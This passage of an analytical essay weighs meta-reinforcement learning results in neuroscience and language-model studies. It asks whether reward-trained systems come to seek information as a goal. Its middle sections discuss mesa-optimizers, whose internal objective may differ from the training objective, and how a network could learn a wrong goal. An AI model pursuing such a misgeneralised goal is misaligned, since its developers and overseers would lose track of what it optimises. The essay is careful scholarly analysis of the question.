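|---|---|---|---|
| Block plasticity in the prefrontal cortex during training | Slower learning across sessions | Slower learning across sessions | Slower learning across sessions |
| Silence the prefrontal cortex in trained animals | Recent rewards lose their influence | Recent rewards lose their influence | Recent rewards lose their influence |
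| Activate dopamine at the outcome of a two-step trial | Next choice changes if dopamine tells the cortex about reward, otherwise little effect | No effect on the next choice | No effect on the next choice |
| Block dopamine throughout training | Cortex fails to track the hidden state, and choices suffer | Cortex tracks the hidden state, but choices suffer | Not tried in these experiments |

The disagreement may be narrower than it looks in the table. Wang and colleagues describe a common view that dopamine trains the striatum, which controls what enters the prefrontal cortex. They recommend repeating their simulations with this more detailed arrangement. Dopamine would then affect the cortex's activity only indirectly, and the remaining question would be what trains the connections within the cortex.

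A task with a hidden fact that never affects reward would help answer this question. Suppose a light on the wall is usually blue for forty trials and then usually green for forty, regardless of what the animal does or earns. A cortex that learns by predicting its next input should learn to track which stretch it is in, because this helps it predict the light. Reward alone would not train it to do this. Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of a maze before they found any food there, suggest that animals learn this kind of structure, although those experiments did not show which part of the brain learned it.

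## What has been inferred from these results about AI systems trained on reward?

Wang and colleagues offered meta-RL as a theory of the prefrontal cortex, but other readers have taken it as evidence about artificial systems. The argument that such systems will seek information runs roughly like this:

- Training on reward over varied tasks produces an inner learning procedure.
- A learning procedure works better with more information.
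- Systems trained on reward will therefore come to seek information as a purpose.

Results from Harlow's task and the two-step task both support the claim about inner learning procedures, although most networks trained on the 2018 version of Harlow's task failed to master it.

The argument needs evidence that networks give up reward to get information, since any learner does better with information than without it. Neither the Harlow task nor the two-step task provides that evidence. The first choice in Harlow's task sacrifices no expected reward, and every choice in the networks' version of the two-step task is equally informative. The eleven-armed bandit is better evidence, because networks did give up reward there. Lange and Sprekeler's experiments are also better evidence, because reward training taught networks not to explore when exploring didn't increase their total reward. A more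 accurate premise would be that reward training favours gathering information to the extent that this raises the reward used in training.

The words "as a purpose" go further still, and neither task bears on them, because information never came apart from reward in either one.

### Purposes and goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish a system's purpose, which is what training shapes it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A system has a goal in this sense only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no goal because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and they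 worry that its objective may differ from the one used in training.

By these definitions, gathering information is already part of the purpose of the network that pulls arm 11 first, because training strengthened the weights that make it do so. Behaviour alone can't establish the more alarming claim that information is one of the network's goals, because the definition of a goal concerns internal structure. On the two-step task, for example, a planner does a small amount of search and a latent-state player does none, yet both make the same choices.

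Hubinger and colleagues also explain how a network could learn the wrong goal. In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for red things would then earn as much reward in training as one that heads for doors. Information could play the same role as the colour. If it always led to reward in training, a network that valued information for itself would score as well as one that valued it for the reward. But if training also included useless information that agents had to give up reward to get, the network that valued information for itself would score worse, and the outer loop would discourage the habit. The network is therefore less likely to learn the wrong goal if training often includes information that isn't worth getting.

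### The 2020 debate

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that meta-RL seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing machine learning research. Botvinick, who co-wrote both DeepMind papers, later described in an interview how a second learning algorithm appeared "out of thin air" when his group trained a recurrent network on related tasks. In *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2020) considered this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards it.

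Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic reinforcement-learning theory. When the agent can't see which arm is best, the best policy depends on past outcomes, so training will produce a network that learns from them. Shah accepted that one could reasonably call this a separate learning algorithm, but objected to treating an expected result as important news. Scholl asked why the researchers had seemed surprised if the result was expected, and pointed out that Duan and colleagues had described their own network in similar terms.

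Shah's objection is sound, but it weakens only part of the argument. If theory predicts that trained networks will gather information whenever doing so increases their reward, the prediction also holds for larger systems, whether or not anyone finds it surprising. The theory doesn't predict that they will keep gathering information when it no longer increases their reward.

Another commenter wrote that the result gave no evidence about the internal structure of models, and so hardly any about mesa-optimization. Scholl later added a note to the post naming Shah and Evan Hubinger among those who disagreed. One of the forum's curators, who had featured the post, withdrew the endorsement and became unsure how important the post was.

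Commenters in the thread also disagreed about what the networks compute. One suggested that a simple rule might be enough, such as usually picking the image that had recently brought the most reward. Another replied that such networks track the evidence as an ideal Bayesian learner would. The simple rule is enough for Harlow's task, but later studies by Mikulik, Ji-An and their colleagues support the Bayesian description for bandits and the two-step task.

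Neither description implies search, however. One reply tried to argue for search from the two-step experiment, which the 2018 paper had presented as evidence of a system that plans by looking ahead. Looking ahead is a kind of search, so this was probably the best evidence for mesa-optimization in the DeepMind results. It became much weaker when Ji-An and Mattar found that such networks resemble the latent-state player.

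### Language models on the psychologists' tasks

Language models can perform many of these tasks in text. In the studies below, researchers described the task in a prompt, added each choice and its outcome to the text, and kept the weights fixed, so any learning took place in the model's activity.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 showed signs of model-based choice on the two-step task but no directed exploration on the Horizon Task. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, found much the same in a comparison of 35 models. The commercial models that could solve the two-step task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was significantly more so. On the Horizon Task, almost all of the seven best-known models scored higher than people while exploring less. Model-based choices on the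 two-step task are therefore not evidence that a system seeks information.

Newer models that reason at length before answering seem to explore about as much as people on simple bandits, though they adapt less well when the payouts keep changing. Reasoning may help more with using evidence than with gathering it. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task that separates the two, and found that extended reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence.

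Nobody seems to have published a test of language models on Harlow's task. A text version would be easy to write, but a model could pass it with the win-stay, lose-shift rule.

A match with human choices is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Centaur predicts people's two-step choices well. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that researchers trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models, given only a description of the task's structure, fitted the human choices about as well. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring a similar mechanism from similar behaviour the "ascription fallacy". Their criticism applies equally to the resemblance between DeepMind's networks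 and rats.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the question of purposes, because its task lets players choose their own goals. People explored gradually, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur all behaved substantially differently from them. Behaving like people in a task with a set goal evidently doesn't carry over to choosing goals.

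### Prediction errors inside a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of Llama 3 70B while it played a simplified two-step task. The model's first choice led to an "apple" or an "orange" place, and its second choice there brought a reward. Over 100 runs of 30 rounds each, the model did much better than chance and often found the best sequence of choices, while the 8-billion-weight version stayed near chance.

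The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the model was computing. This second network learns to rebuild the model's activity from a small number of active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the reward prediction error of a simulated learner. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model scored worse and its choices were less like the learner's. Removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make the model's choices less like the learner's. So the first feature contributes to the model's learning, although its correlation with the error accounts for only about a third of the variation.

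Developers had trained the model to predict text, and the researchers gave it no reward training on this task, so a signal resembling a reward prediction error can evidently form without the outer loop of meta-RL. Similar signals appeared when the model was predicting the next item in a sequence with no rewards. These results fit the view, based on Kuo's networks and Blanco-Pozo's model of the cortex, that training on prediction can produce much of what an inner learning procedure needs.

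The experiment provides less evidence about planning or exploration. Each choice always led to the same place, so there were no rare transitions that could distinguish model-based from model-free learning. The simulated learner that fitted best was model-free, and the researchers compared it only with one that ignored future reward and one that repeated past choices. They also told the model to explore more at the beginning and made its first seven rounds random.

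### Training language agents across attempts

Since late 2025, several groups have applied meta-RL directly to language models. Reward training for language agents usually treats each attempt at a task as separate. These groups instead let the model try the same task several times, keep the earlier attempts in its text input, and reward it for later successes as well.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in this way. Each trial allowed up to three attempts and ended at the first success. A success on the second attempt counted 0.6 times as much as one on the first, and a success on the third counted 0.36 times as much. The table compares the percentage of tasks this model solved with the percentage solved using the best of the ordinary training methods.

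| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | Training across attempts, first attempt | Training across attempts, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and much better later, as would be expected if it gave up early reward to gather information. Under the training objective, the later gains outweighed the early losses. On Minesweeper, its discounted score was about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for ordinary training.

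But the new model's first score may also be lower because it practised first attempts only a third as often. To keep the amount of training equal, Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary method 24 separate attempts at each task and the new method eight series of up to three. The gain on Sokoban can't come from uncovering hidden facts, because the whole board is visible from the start.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the price of exploring. They rewarded each attempt for its improvement on the one before, so over three attempts the rewards add up to

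R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Only the final attempt counts in this sum, so, as Yang and colleagues note, the model has no incentive to do well on the first two. They also discounted later attempts by 0.6, which gives some credit for succeeding on the first. Success on WebShop rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. The model may well have gathered information early, but with an objective like this it loses almost no reward by doing so, much as in Harlow's task.

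A more demanding test is whether exploration carries over to new kinds of task. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The 8-billion-weight model solved 55% of mazes on the third attempt, up from 22% before training, and 59% of Mastermind codes, up from 27%. Ordinary reward training on the same games gave 45% and 21%. The 14-billion-weight model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Unlike DeepMind's networks, these models received no bonus for varied choices during training.

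Lin and colleagues also counted how many new places the model visited after failing. On its second attempt, it visited 1.64 on average before training, 4.11 after ordinary reward training and 4.69 after training across attempts. Most of the increase came with ordinary training. Trying a new route after a failed one is also the best way to succeed on the present attempt, so the model can visit new places without lowering its chance of success on that attempt.

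### What limits the comparison

Lin and colleagues attribute their model's exploration to the training objective alone, without an instruction to reflect. But they prompt the model to "leverage information gathered from earlier episodes to succeed faster". Jiang and colleagues prompt their model after each attempt to write down what went wrong and a plan for the next one. DeepMind's networks received no instructions and had to learn from reward that past outcomes were useful.

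| | DeepMind's bandit network | Language models on the two-step task | Language models trained across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 48 recurrent units | Up to 175 billion weights or more | 4 to 14 billion weights |
| Earlier training | None | Large amounts of text | Large amounts of text |
| Reward training on related tasks | 20,000 episodes | None by the researchers | Yes, on games and simulated tasks |
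| Instructions | None | A written description of the task | A written description, often with advice on using past attempts |

The difference in earlier training matters most for the argument about purposes. Text written by people contains many accounts of trying things out, testing guesses and learning from failure, so reward training may only strengthen a strategy that a language model had already learned from such text. Lin and colleagues used 100 training steps, which is very few for learning to explore from nothing. DeepMind's networks started from random weights and so give cleaner evidence about reward, but DeepMind tested them on tasks closely related to their training tasks. Showing that a general tendency to seek information can grow from reward alone would require a network that starts without the text and still explores in a kind of task it has never encountered.
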